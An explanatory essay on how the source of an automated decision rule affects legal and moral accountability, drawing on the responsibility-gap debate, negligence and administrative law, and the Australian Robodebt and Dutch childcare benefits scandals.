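# Does the source of a decision rule change who is accountable for AI harms?

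## Three sources of a decision rule and what accountability means

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide, or help decide, what happens to people, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a job interview, or when a car brakes. Every such system has a decision rule, which determines its output for a given input. For most of the history of computing, people wrote these rules. Many rules now come from training on data, and more recently organisations have begun to give individual decisions to language models, which are programs that produce text and can work through a file from a short written instruction.

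When such a system cuts off the wrong person's income or hits a pedestrian, somebody has to answer for it. Some philosophers have argued for two decades that the source of the rule affects who is accountable, at least when nobody wrote the rule. Many lawyers think the source matters much less. The evidence comes from welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, cancelled humanities grants in the United States, court cases on trading, hiring, driving and chatbots, recent statutes, and experiments on how people cheat and whom they blame.

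### One screening tool, built three ways

Suppose a welfare agency receives more claims than its staff can check. It wants software to select the claims an officer should review before payment.

The oldest way to build this is a points table. Officials decide that a claim earns two points if the declared income differs from the tax record by more than a tenth, two more if the claimant has moved house in the past six months, and so on, with a review at four points. This is a hand-written rule, meaning that people stated it explicitly, in code or in a table. The officials who drafted it chose it, and a memo probably records their names. Anyone who reads the table can foresee its errors. A seasonal worker with uneven income who has just moved will score four points despite doing nothing wrong, and a caseworker, a claimant's lawyer or a journalist could work that out before the first claim arrives.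 To change the rule, the agency edits a line. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes rule-based systems in general as easier to predict because the same input produces the same output.

Suppose instead that the agency gives a contractor ten years of past claims, each marked honest or fraudulent. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model's scores fit those marks as well as they can. The result is a learned policy, a decision rule that training extracted from data and that nobody wrote out or chose line by line. People did choose the data, the target, the inputs and the score that triggers a review, and such choices can do great damage. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives the example of an American health-risk algorithm that biased access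 to extra care against Black patients because its designers had used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need.

Nobody can tell from the learned model's parameters which honest claimant it will flag. The contractor and the agency can still measure how often it errs by running it on old claims kept out of the training, and they can break the errors down by group. An experienced officer might also foresee that if investigators concentrated on one district during those ten years, the records will show more fraud there. The model is harder to correct than a table because it has no line to delete. The agency can move the cut-off or switch the tool off, but retraining usually means going back to the contractor.

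In the newest version, an official instructs a general-purpose language model to read the file, flag the claim if anything looks suspicious, and explain why in two sentences. Model-generated reasoning here means that the model then decides case by case, usually with a written rationale. The official set part of the standard by choosing the word "suspicious", and the company that trained the model shaped how the model interprets that word, quite possibly without considering welfare claims. Neither can easily foresee the errors, because the official knows little about the training and the company knows nothing about the claimants. Trial runs on old files would help, if somebody does them. The official can rewrite the instruction in a minute without an engineer, but the effect of the new wording is hard to know without testing again, and the company can replace the underlying model on its own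 schedule.

A model produces its rationale for a decision by the same statistical process as the decision itself. The Law Commission warned that such answers are "not necessarily reliable" as evidence of how an output came about. A rationale may therefore be sensible and look like the explanation that a points table provides without showing how the model reached its decision.

Most real systems combine more than one source. A statistician may estimate weights from data, and officials may then round them into a points table. A learned score needs a cut-off, which a person usually sets by hand. A language model uses learned parameters to write its reasoning, and its instruction may contain a points table. The labels are still useful because they can apply to parts of a system as well as to whole systems. For example, a badly chosen cut-off is an error in the hand-written part of a system, even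 if the score was learned from data.

### Who answers, and in what sense

The developer is whoever designs, trains or sells the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions about others, here the welfare agency. A regulator is a public body that sets conditions on such systems and can investigate or penalise the firms and agencies that develop or deploy them. An agency that uses a points table is often both developer and deployer. A language model involves at least one outside company and often two, since a software firm may have built the screening product on another company's model.

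Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear legal, political or professional consequences for it. It is wider than blame, the moral judgement that someone is at fault. Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, list five conditions for blame from the philosophical literature: the person must be a moral agent, must have caused the outcome, must have known enough, must have acted freely and must have done something wrong. They add that in practice people often blame others without checking these conditions. A company can meet hardly any of them and still be liable, meaning it has a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, because legislatures and courts sometimes impose liability without fault.

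Political accountability requires a minister to explain the screening tool to parliament, and the minister may lose office over it, whether or not a court would find the ministry careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, treat public agents' duty to explain themselves to a public forum as a separate kind of responsibility that can fail in its own way. They worry that AI moves discretion from officials to technical staff and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise. A points table drafted by a consultancy would raise some of the same worry.

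### The law in outline

Negligence is the ordinary legal claim for carelessness. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by falling below a reasonable standard, and thereby caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of harm. To decide causation, courts normally start with the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the breach.

The claimant can answer that question for a points table by deleting the offending line and adding up the score again. A learned policy can't be checked so simply. The Law Commission notes that if nobody knows why a system produced an output, it may be hard to prove that better training or testing would have prevented it. The defendant may also argue that the unpredicted output was an intervening cause, an event that breaks the chain between conduct and harm. The claimant will probably need to pay an expert,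 and the developer may refuse to disclose the model's details as trade secrets.

Courts dealt with liability in supply chains long before AI. *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case of the snail in the bottle of ginger beer, established that a producer could be liable for a drink sold through a retailer. A July 2026 legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that promotes English law for new technology, sets out how liability for AI is likely to work in England. Whittaker, a member of its expert group, summarises the statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and so will the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model will in most circumstances not be liable for uses it could not foresee. In the language-model version, most of the legal risk would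 therefore fall on the firm that built the screening product and the organisation that ran it. The statement does not cover AI use by public authorities, though, so it fits a private insurer with the same tool better than it fits the agency.

Strict product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Courts have two main tests for a design defect, which is a flaw in the plan itself and so present in every unit. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, and in particular considers whether an alternative design would have reduced the danger without spoiling the product or adding unreasonable cost. This second test brings back much of the inquiry into reasonable conduct that strict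 liability was supposed to avoid. For a learned policy, the "alternative design" might be different training data, and showing that it would have worked could require training another model.

Product liability may not apply to the welfare tool, because it deals mainly with injury and property damage, and a stopped payment is normally neither. Whittaker reports that software supplied without a physical product is also unlikely to count as "goods" under the United Kingdom's current statute. That exclusion would cover both a points table in code and a language model.

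A claimant against a public agency is more likely to use administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. Legislatures often give agencies delegated discretion, the power to choose among several lawful outcomes. The agency must then consider the relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones, and it must not "fetter" its discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that it ignores individual circumstances. If the agency has a duty to give reasons, they must be clear and full enough for the person affected to understand what it took into account and decide whether to challenge the result.

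These duties raise different problems for the three versions of the tool. The points table is easy to explain, but it is the most obvious candidate for fettering if officers simply follow the score. With the learned policy, it is hard to prove what the system ignored. In the Law Commission's example of a spousal visa, relationship status is relevant and hair colour is not, but it may be impossible to establish that an opaque model ignored hair colour. The language model will supply reasons on request, but if these do not describe how it reached the decision, the agency may have given the claimant a plausible but false explanation. Burges Salmon's *Future law reform* points out that the United Kingdom has no specific legal framework for automated decisions by public bodies, and that its existing public law developed around human decisions. The Law Commission has put the subject on its list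 of new projects.

### The responsibility gap

All of this assumes that a person or organisation behind the software could have done better. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine this assumption. Most people accept his starting point, that a person is responsible only for what she can control. Control requires that she know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. An operating manual passes control from manufacturer to operator by telling the operator what the machine will do. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Matthias then continues the argument with five premises.

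1. As programming moves from explicit code to neural networks, and on to programs that evolve other programs, the programmer loses control. She becomes a "creator" of "software organisms" whose exact code she does not know and cannot check for errors.
2. The machine's behaviour depends less on a fixed initial program and more on what the machine meets in its operating environment.
3. A machine that has to adapt cannot keep programming, training and operation apart. It learns on the job, so it also makes its mistakes on the job.
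4. In a growing number of situations no human expert can supervise the machine, because it has more information than the expert, or works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, since simple, checkable algorithms cannot handle tasks like traffic control or automated medical diagnosis.

Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and that blaming the programmer or the operator anyway would be unjust. In one example, a lift system that learns traffic patterns in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. The argument mostly doesn't apply to older expert systems, because people can inspect and correct their stored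 rules. It therefore depends on the source of the rule, and it applies to the learned policy but not to the points table.

Only the first premise clearly applies to the benefits tool. The second and third fit badly because the contractor trains the model once and then freezes it, so it does not learn during use, and the agency can test the same model it will use. The fourth is doubtful because officers could read every flagged file, and if they don't, it is usually because somebody decided not to pay for it.

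### The reply: people still choose

The usual answer is that accountability depends on people's decisions to train the system, how much to test it, and whether to deploy it, rather than on control over its individual outputs. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) argues this for tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Kim describes harm from AI as "AI-mediated" rather than caused by AI, and says the real difficulty is that many people contribute to it at a distance. In Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, John Villasenor argues that because companies advertise a product's ability to learn and set their prices accordingly, they should also bear the loss when the learning goes wrong.

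Hilbert offers the most developed version. Human intention enters at five layers: the training objective, the training itself, the deployment, the user's prompt, and the oversight afterwards. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. The company made the die and chose to let people roll it, so it is accountable for the odds even though it did not pick the face that came up. On this view, responsibility can diminish along the chain but never disappears. Hilbert allows one exception, a system that could rewrite all its own objectives without human input, but does not think such a system exists.

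Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, gives the example of a negligent engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle, makes no effort to anticipate its risks, and sends it out, where it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but surely she is to blame. A responsibility gap can therefore open only where everyone took due care, and Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to say when, where everyone did take such care, the machine's autonomy excuses conduct that would otherwise deserve blame. This challenge does not show that no such cases exist. Even Calderonio (2025), who in *The Start Button Problem* grounds responsibility in the human act of switching a machine on, concedes that when robots in a car factory improvise around a missing part, holding the person who pressed the button responsible for the whole result "may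 be too much".

Much of the disagreement is about what exactly a person has to foresee. Matthias anticipated the argument that knowing the odds is enough and rejected it in a footnote. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against a particular error, and so does not settle who is responsible for it. Hilbert thinks knowledge of the odds is enough. English negligence law is closer to Hilbert on foreseeability. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover, after extensive tests without a single such accident. The exact mechanism need not be foreseeable, as long as harm of that kind is a foreseeable risk of running a robot near infants. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to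 be liable for what it does in autonomous mode. Matthias drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same loss of human control.

But foreseeability is only one element of negligence. If the robot's makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty and the infant's family recovers nothing from them in negligence. Strict liability could compensate the family, though it would not make anybody blameworthy. This gap in blame is not unique to learning machines, since many accidents between careful people end the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further and argue that bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machine learning, because so many people contribute to each decision. If they are right, a points table can leave a gap in blame too.

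The hard case for both camps is a careful agency that tests its learned model, publishes the error rates, has officers read every flagged file, and still stops payments to a family whose circumstances were unlike any in the tests. Matthias would call that a responsibility gap. For the Law Commission it would be a possible liability gap, and whether the law should close it depends on the purpose of liability.

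## Robodebt, a hand-written rule in Australian welfare

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to claim back welfare payments. Officials devised its rule, a few lines of arithmetic, without machine learning, and anyone could have predicted its mistakes by working through the calculation by hand. Matthias's responsibility gap requires a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict, so it can't explain what went wrong here. If it is easier to hold people accountable for a rule that a person wrote, it should have been easy to hold people accountable for Robodebt.

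The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly by taking money out of their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, made 57 recommendations. Courts and integrity bodies were still dealing with the consequences in 2026.

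### The arithmetic

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings every fortnight. The tax office held annual totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the system compared those totals with the reported earnings.

1. It took the person's employment income for the year from tax-office records.
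2. It divided that total by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. For each fortnight on benefits, it compared this average with the income the person had reported.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they could not prove it, or did not reply, the agency treated the average as their real income and demanded the "overpaid" benefit back.

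Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, and averaging it over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each. The worker therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 altogether.

The size of the debt depends on the income test. In a simplified version, the benefit might be A$500 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone with no income should get A$500, and someone earning A$1,000 should get A$50. The system would bill a person who owes nothing A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total.

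Averaging works for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. They also had to disprove the average themselves. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some needed payslips that were at least five years old.

Compliance officers had used income averaging long before Robodebt, but as a last resort, after they had tried to contact the recipient and looked for information from employers and other third parties. Robodebt kept the formula but replaced the officer's judgement about when to use it with a software default, which went straight to the average when a person did not respond. The original plan projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion, and officers could hardly have made that many individual inquiries.

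### How the rule got through Cabinet

The Department of Human Services ran the payments and designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation behind it. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. They could reach that view from a description of the calculation, without seeing any software. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, received the warning in a written brief. He signed the brief, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the legislative change it needed.

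When the expenditure committee of Cabinet approved the proposal on 25 March, the averaging rule was still explicit, but the text the ministers approved no longer mentioned it. The text stated that the method of assessing income would not change and that no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told two Social Services officials that the revised scheme would not involve averaging, and had edited the proposal to match.

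Dishonesty was only part of the problem. The anti-corruption investigators accepted that two of the officials who developed the scheme honestly saw no difference in principle between automatic averaging and the earlier practice of averaging as a last resort. Two of the Social Services officials who had first objected came to agree within weeks. The investigators blamed a rushed timetable, pressure from a deputy secretary, and "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that built the scheme. They thought that with competent independent legal advice, the scheme would very likely have been dropped or gone ahead only with new legislation.

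### The checks that failed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined the lawyers, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme. The tribunal reviewed individual benefit decisions, and Beach notes that it rejected averaging in numerous cases. But each decision concerned one person's debt, and the government kept averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission's recommendations include a system for publishing important social security rulings and another for bringing them to the attention of senior officials.

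The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government administration, had a better chance to stop it. After heavy public criticism, the office opened an investigation in January 2017, and Human Services paused the scheme to make improvements. The Ombudsman asked Social Services for its legal advice. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, intentionally misled the office. Wilson left the 2014 advice out of the first response, then provided it but falsely said it concerned a different proposal.

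The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission summarises the report as finding that the system complied with legislation and policy. The Royal Commission thought the Ombudsman had avoided the legal question. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the acting Ombudsman took none of the available steps to resolve that question and left out draft text about legality. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", because the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and helped its defenders deflect criticism. Social Services' deception explains some of this failure, but not why the Ombudsman's office left out its own draft text.

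Human Services had also hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme. PwC nearly finished its final report, but the department paid the full fee without receiving the report. The anti-corruption investigators concluded that a deputy secretary had probably told PwC not to deliver it, for fear it would leak or be released under freedom-of-information law. The minister had already seen the main findings in a slide presentation, so withholding the report kept them from the public but not from the government.

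In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department left the opinion as a draft. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, also concluded in September 2019 that averaging was unlawful.

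### Who paid

The first court ruling on averaging came in a test case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund of about A$1,700 the government had taken. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared by consent that the debt was invalid, because an average could not establish that Amato owed anything. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a press statement, describes this as a finding that the scheme was unlawful. However, the orders covered only Amato's debt, and no judge had to decide the point after a trial. The government then stopped raising debts from averages alone, cancelled the old ones and repaid the money.

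A class action had begun in the same month, with claims in negligence and unjust enrichment. It settled in 2021 for A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for certain members of the group. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and two members of the class action used them to try to reopen the settlement, alleging misfeasance in public office. To prove this tort, they had to show that an official acted beyond their powers and knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the likely harm.

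The parties agreed a second settlement in September 2025. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class-action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The national government will pay up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of the first settlement, and up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their category, or an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments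 in mid-2028.

A settlement does not establish that anyone committed the tort. Beach commented that misfeasance would have been hard to prove against individual officials at trial, because it depends on what each of them knew. If the claimants had proved it, holding the Commonwealth liable would have been "smooth sailing", since the officials were doing their jobs. The claimants named five people, all senior managers or senior lawyers, and no programmers.

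### Who was personally at fault

The Royal Commission criticised ministers and officials by name. It found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled. The brief had told him that averaging needed new legislation, and he should have asked why the final proposal said the opposite a few weeks later. Beach quotes its findings that Alan Tudge, minister for human services from 2016, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023) reports its finding that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In a sealed chapter, the Commission found that the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, dishonestly refrained from advising that averaging was unlawful.

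That chapter referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: Morrison, Campbell, Musolino, Withnell, Wilson and another Social Services official, Catherine Halbert. The commission at first declined to investigate. Its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent delegate then reversed the decision, according to the commission's *Operation Myrtleford additional information*. In March 2026 the commission concluded that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not.

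The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed most sharply with the Royal Commission about Morrison. It accepted the constitutional convention that a minister answers for the department's failures regardless of personal fault, but it was investigating personal honesty, and it thought he had good reason to trust the proposal. The heads of both departments had vouched for it, it was one of 51 from the portfolio in that budget, and ministers mostly worked from summaries by the finance department. If Morrison had asked about the change, officials would probably have reassured him. The Royal Commission is more persuasive on the narrower question of whether he should have asked, since a legal objection had disappeared within weeks. But failing to ask is much less serious than corruption, and the investigators found no good evidence that he suspected anything.

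The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer anyone to prosecutors. It considered the evidence against Withnell and Wilson too weak for a criminal trial, because the law bars prosecutors from using what the two admitted in the Commission's hearings.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, the opening of its report on the Robodebt disciplinary inquiries, lists 16 referrals. Parliament had to amend the law in 2024 to make clear that the inquiries could cover former heads of departments. That September, the public service commissioner announced that 12 of the 16 people referred, including Campbell, had breached the code of conduct. Those who had already left the service could not be demoted or fined.

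The government took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017. In Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), she called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

### Did an explicit rule make accountability easier?

The hand-written rule made accountability easier in some ways. Lawyers could assess it from a paragraph of description before the scheme existed, which they could not have done with a learned policy such as the risk score in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Causation was as easy to check as with a points table, because the agency could recalculate a debt from the person's actual fortnightly income. The 2026 settlement relies on this. It separates people whose debts rested wholly on averaging from those whose debts the agency later recalculated, and compares what the agency took from the second group with the recalculated sum.

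But someone with the power to stop the scheme had to read the rule and understand the law. Cabinet was given a misleading description, the Ombudsman was given misleading answers, and recipients received letters about a mismatch between two income figures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and make their "business rules and algorithms" available to independent experts. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. Publishing the rule would probably have exposed the averaging problem within days, since the worked example above requires only division, but it would not have forced the government to act. Critics had identified the problem by the end of 2016, and the scheme ran for almost three more years.

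The explicit rule was least useful for deciding who was personally at fault. It showed how the system treated a person's income, but not which officials knew this was unlawful. Investigators had to work that out from emails, drafts and testimony. Two official inquiries with much of the same evidence reached different conclusions about four of six people. Investigators would have had the same difficulty if the rule had come from a trained model.

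### When does a programmer make policy?

The American legal scholar Danielle Citron described a related problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008), well before Robodebt. She argued that programmers make policy when they translate law into code. Statutes are often vague or full of exceptions, but code has to be exact, so someone must choose an interpretation, often without legal training or authority. Her main example was a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. One refused food assistance to people with past drug convictions, contrary to state law.

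Citron notes that American law has separate safeguards for individual decisions and general rules. A person facing an individual decision should get notice and a hearing, while an agency making a general rule should normally publish a draft and let the public comment. A coding choice both changes the rule for everyone and decides individual cases, and it can escape both safeguards. Citron therefore wanted systems to record the rules behind each decision, agencies to publish and test their code, and hearing officers to explain any reliance on a computer's output. She also opposed automating decisions that call for discretion.

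Robodebt fits only half of this argument. Officials planned to use averaging from the beginning, so it did not come from programmers misreading the statute. But the software changed how the government established a debt, without the legislation that government lawyers had said was needed. The main policy choice was in the fifth step, where the government treated an average as fact if the recipient did not reply.

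Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, reached a similar position in 2019. Teachers had complained that a ministry algorithm ignored their preferences and sent them to provinces far from home. In April the court held that a coded procedure is still a general administrative rule, which people make and the machine only applies. The rule must therefore meet the ordinary requirements of transparency, reasonableness and proportionality, and a judge must be able to review it in full. The court also held that officials must exercise their discretion when they design the rule, by weighing the interests involved and providing for unusual cases, rather than leave it to the software. They must then keep testing and updating the system. In further rulings that December, the court added that the public authority remains responsible for the decision, and that a supplier cannot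 use trade secrecy to keep the rule from the people it affects.

Under the Italian approach, the Australian department would have exercised its discretion in 2015, when it chose what to do about people who did not reply. A court could have asked the department to justify that choice without first identifying the manager or programmer who made it. This approach is harder to apply to a learned policy, because no official writes the general rule that the judge would review.

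## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its learned risk score

For years the Dutch tax office demanded childcare benefit back from parents who had done little or nothing wrong, sometimes tens of thousands of euros from one household. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Two decision rules contributed to the harm, though many accounts blame an algorithm. The first was a risk model, trained on past applications, that picked families for officials to check. The second was people's strict interpretation of the benefits law, which then turned small errors into demands for full repayment. The risk model did not calculate debts, unlike the averaging formula in Robodebt.

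### All or nothing

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs through the benefits department of the tax office. The department pays in advance, before checking the claim, and recovers overpayments later. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, notes in its July 2020 investigation of the department, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, that this arrangement was a political choice. It made debts likely even among honest parents, who had to estimate their income and childcare hours.

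The debts were large because of how officials and judges read the law. Until October 2019, they held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of a year's childcare costs was entitled to no benefit for that year. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000 and the parent owed €2,000. If she could prove she had paid only €1,500, the department could demand the whole €10,000 back. A proportionate reading would have reduced the benefit in line with the missing €500, leaving her to repay about €420.

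That result did not require software. The same reading applied whether a family came to the department's attention through the risk model, a tip-off or a fraud investigation. From 2013 a special team investigated childcare agencies it suspected of organised fraud, and in one early case the department stopped the benefits of around 300 families because they used the same agency.

### How staff trained the model

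In November 2021, Alexandra van Huffelen, then the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, explained the model to parliament in a letter (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). The department used the model for childcare and rent benefits from April 2013 to November 2019.

Staff and data specialists began with a list of possible indicators, such as income, number of children, existing benefit debts, and the distance between home and nursery. They then gave the model examples of applications that officers had already checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. Training discarded the indicators that did not predict errors and set cut-offs for the others. For example, a distance of more than ten kilometres might count as risky. Training also gave more weight to indicators that better separated correct from incorrect applications. A small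 parental contribution often counted heavily, because officers had found more errors in such files.

Every month the model gave each pending application or change a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than nine in ten scored below 0.2. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, officers received the 100 childcare applications with the highest scores. If they received 100 every month, they would have reviewed roughly 8,000 files from the model in six and a half years. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, so many of these parents probably came under suspicion another way.

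Officers' findings on the selected files went back into the training data, together with some files chosen at random. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls the result a "discriminatory loop". Extra checks on one group find more errors in that group, so the retrained model flags it again. Enough random checks can correct for this.

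They can't correct for wrong labels. Van Huffelen concedes in her letter that officers wrongly reduced benefits when parents did not send documents or the department failed to record them properly. Such a file would presumably have entered the training data as an incorrect application. The model would then have learned to give higher risk scores to families like those the department had already mistreated.

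### Nationality

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applicants without it received a higher risk score, while dual nationals with a Dutch passport counted as Dutch. Staff included the indicator partly because of what the Dutch call the Bulgarian fraud, in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Staff had also found that foreign applicants made more mistakes, sometimes because they struggled with the forms. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After the department explained it, he accepted that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but warned that they could be in practice.

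The influence of nationality then shrank as the training data included more correct applications from foreigners. Staff removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer predicted errors, and from the rent model after April 2019. People had added the discriminatory input and training gradually made it useless, which is nearly the reverse of the usual worry about learned rules.

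According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds of being selected by the model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for everyone else in 2014, and still 5.74 times as high in 2018. Indicators other than nationality probably explain part of this gap, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, whom the nationality indicator treated as Dutch. In late 2019, the department reported that its 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications came disproportionately from single parents, city residents, foreigners, and families with incomes under €20,000. Van Huffelen thought demography explained some of this, since the poorest families receive the largest benefits, but she could not rule out bias.

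### What the officer knew

The officer who opened a high-risk file did not know the score or the reason for it. The officer compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for evidence if something seemed wrong. During this review, a new applicant could wait months for the first payment. An existing claimant kept receiving the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

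An officer who did not know what had raised the score could not tell the parent what to clear up. Human review also removed a legal protection, even though the reviewer did not know why the model had selected the file. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens held that this restriction did not apply because an officer assessed every file the model selected.

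This secrecy was not technically necessary, because each round of training produced a scorecard of indicators and points that a person could read much like a hand-written points table. On the scorecard for May 2018, nationality was worth either 8 points or minus 1. But the department had not documented any training before March 2016, so the authority could not check for itself how the model had used nationality in its first three years.

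### Who answered for the repayment rule

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed parliament for passing harsh laws, ministers and civil servants for enforcing them, and the administrative courts for upholding decisions harsher than the law required. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister, won the election and led the next government. In 2024 a second, wider parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy again faulted all three branches of the state.

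The courts admitted their part in the scandal. The Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for benefit disputes, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019. Two years later, it reviewed its own judgments and acknowledged that it should have abandoned that reading sooner. The district courts published a similar review. Since the Council changed course without waiting for parliament to change the law, its judges could have chosen the milder reading earlier.

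Criminal law played almost no part in the response to the scandal. In May 2020 the finance ministry reported its own tax office to prosecutors for possible discrimination and extortion by officials, which in Dutch law includes knowingly demanding money a person does not owe. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation. Dutch courts treat the central state as immune from prosecution, so a case would have needed individual suspects.

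### Who answered for the model

The data protection authority examined the model and held the finance minister responsible as the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how an organisation uses personal data. It asked four questions to decide whether the nationality indicator was discriminatory.

1. Were Dutch and foreign applicants in comparable situations?
2. Did the model distinguish between them?
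3. Did the distinction put one group at a disadvantage?
4. Was there a reasonable and objective justification?

The first three questions were easy to answer. The department had the burden of proof on the fourth and failed to meet it because a better indicator was available. Foreigners are entitled to the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, so the model could have combined nationality with residence status. This resembles the search for an alternative design in product liability, except that here one sentence was enough to describe the alternative, without retraining a model.

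In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the minister €2.75 million. The law requires the authority to consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent. It based its answer on what a public body should have done with sensitive data about people who depend on that body, rather than on what any official wanted. It also held false statements against the minister. In July 2017 the head of the tax office had told the authority that the department did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and the department did not correct this until April 2019.

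The fine had three parts: €750,000 for storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, €1 million for the nationality indicator in the model, and €1 million for using nationality in investigations of organised fraud. People chose the search terms in those investigations. In 2014, staff requested data on just over 6,000 benefit applicants because they were Ghanaian, although the staff's own analysis found no link between nationality and abuse. The authority called this use of nationality extremely improper, but imposed the same fine for it as for the indicator in the learned model.

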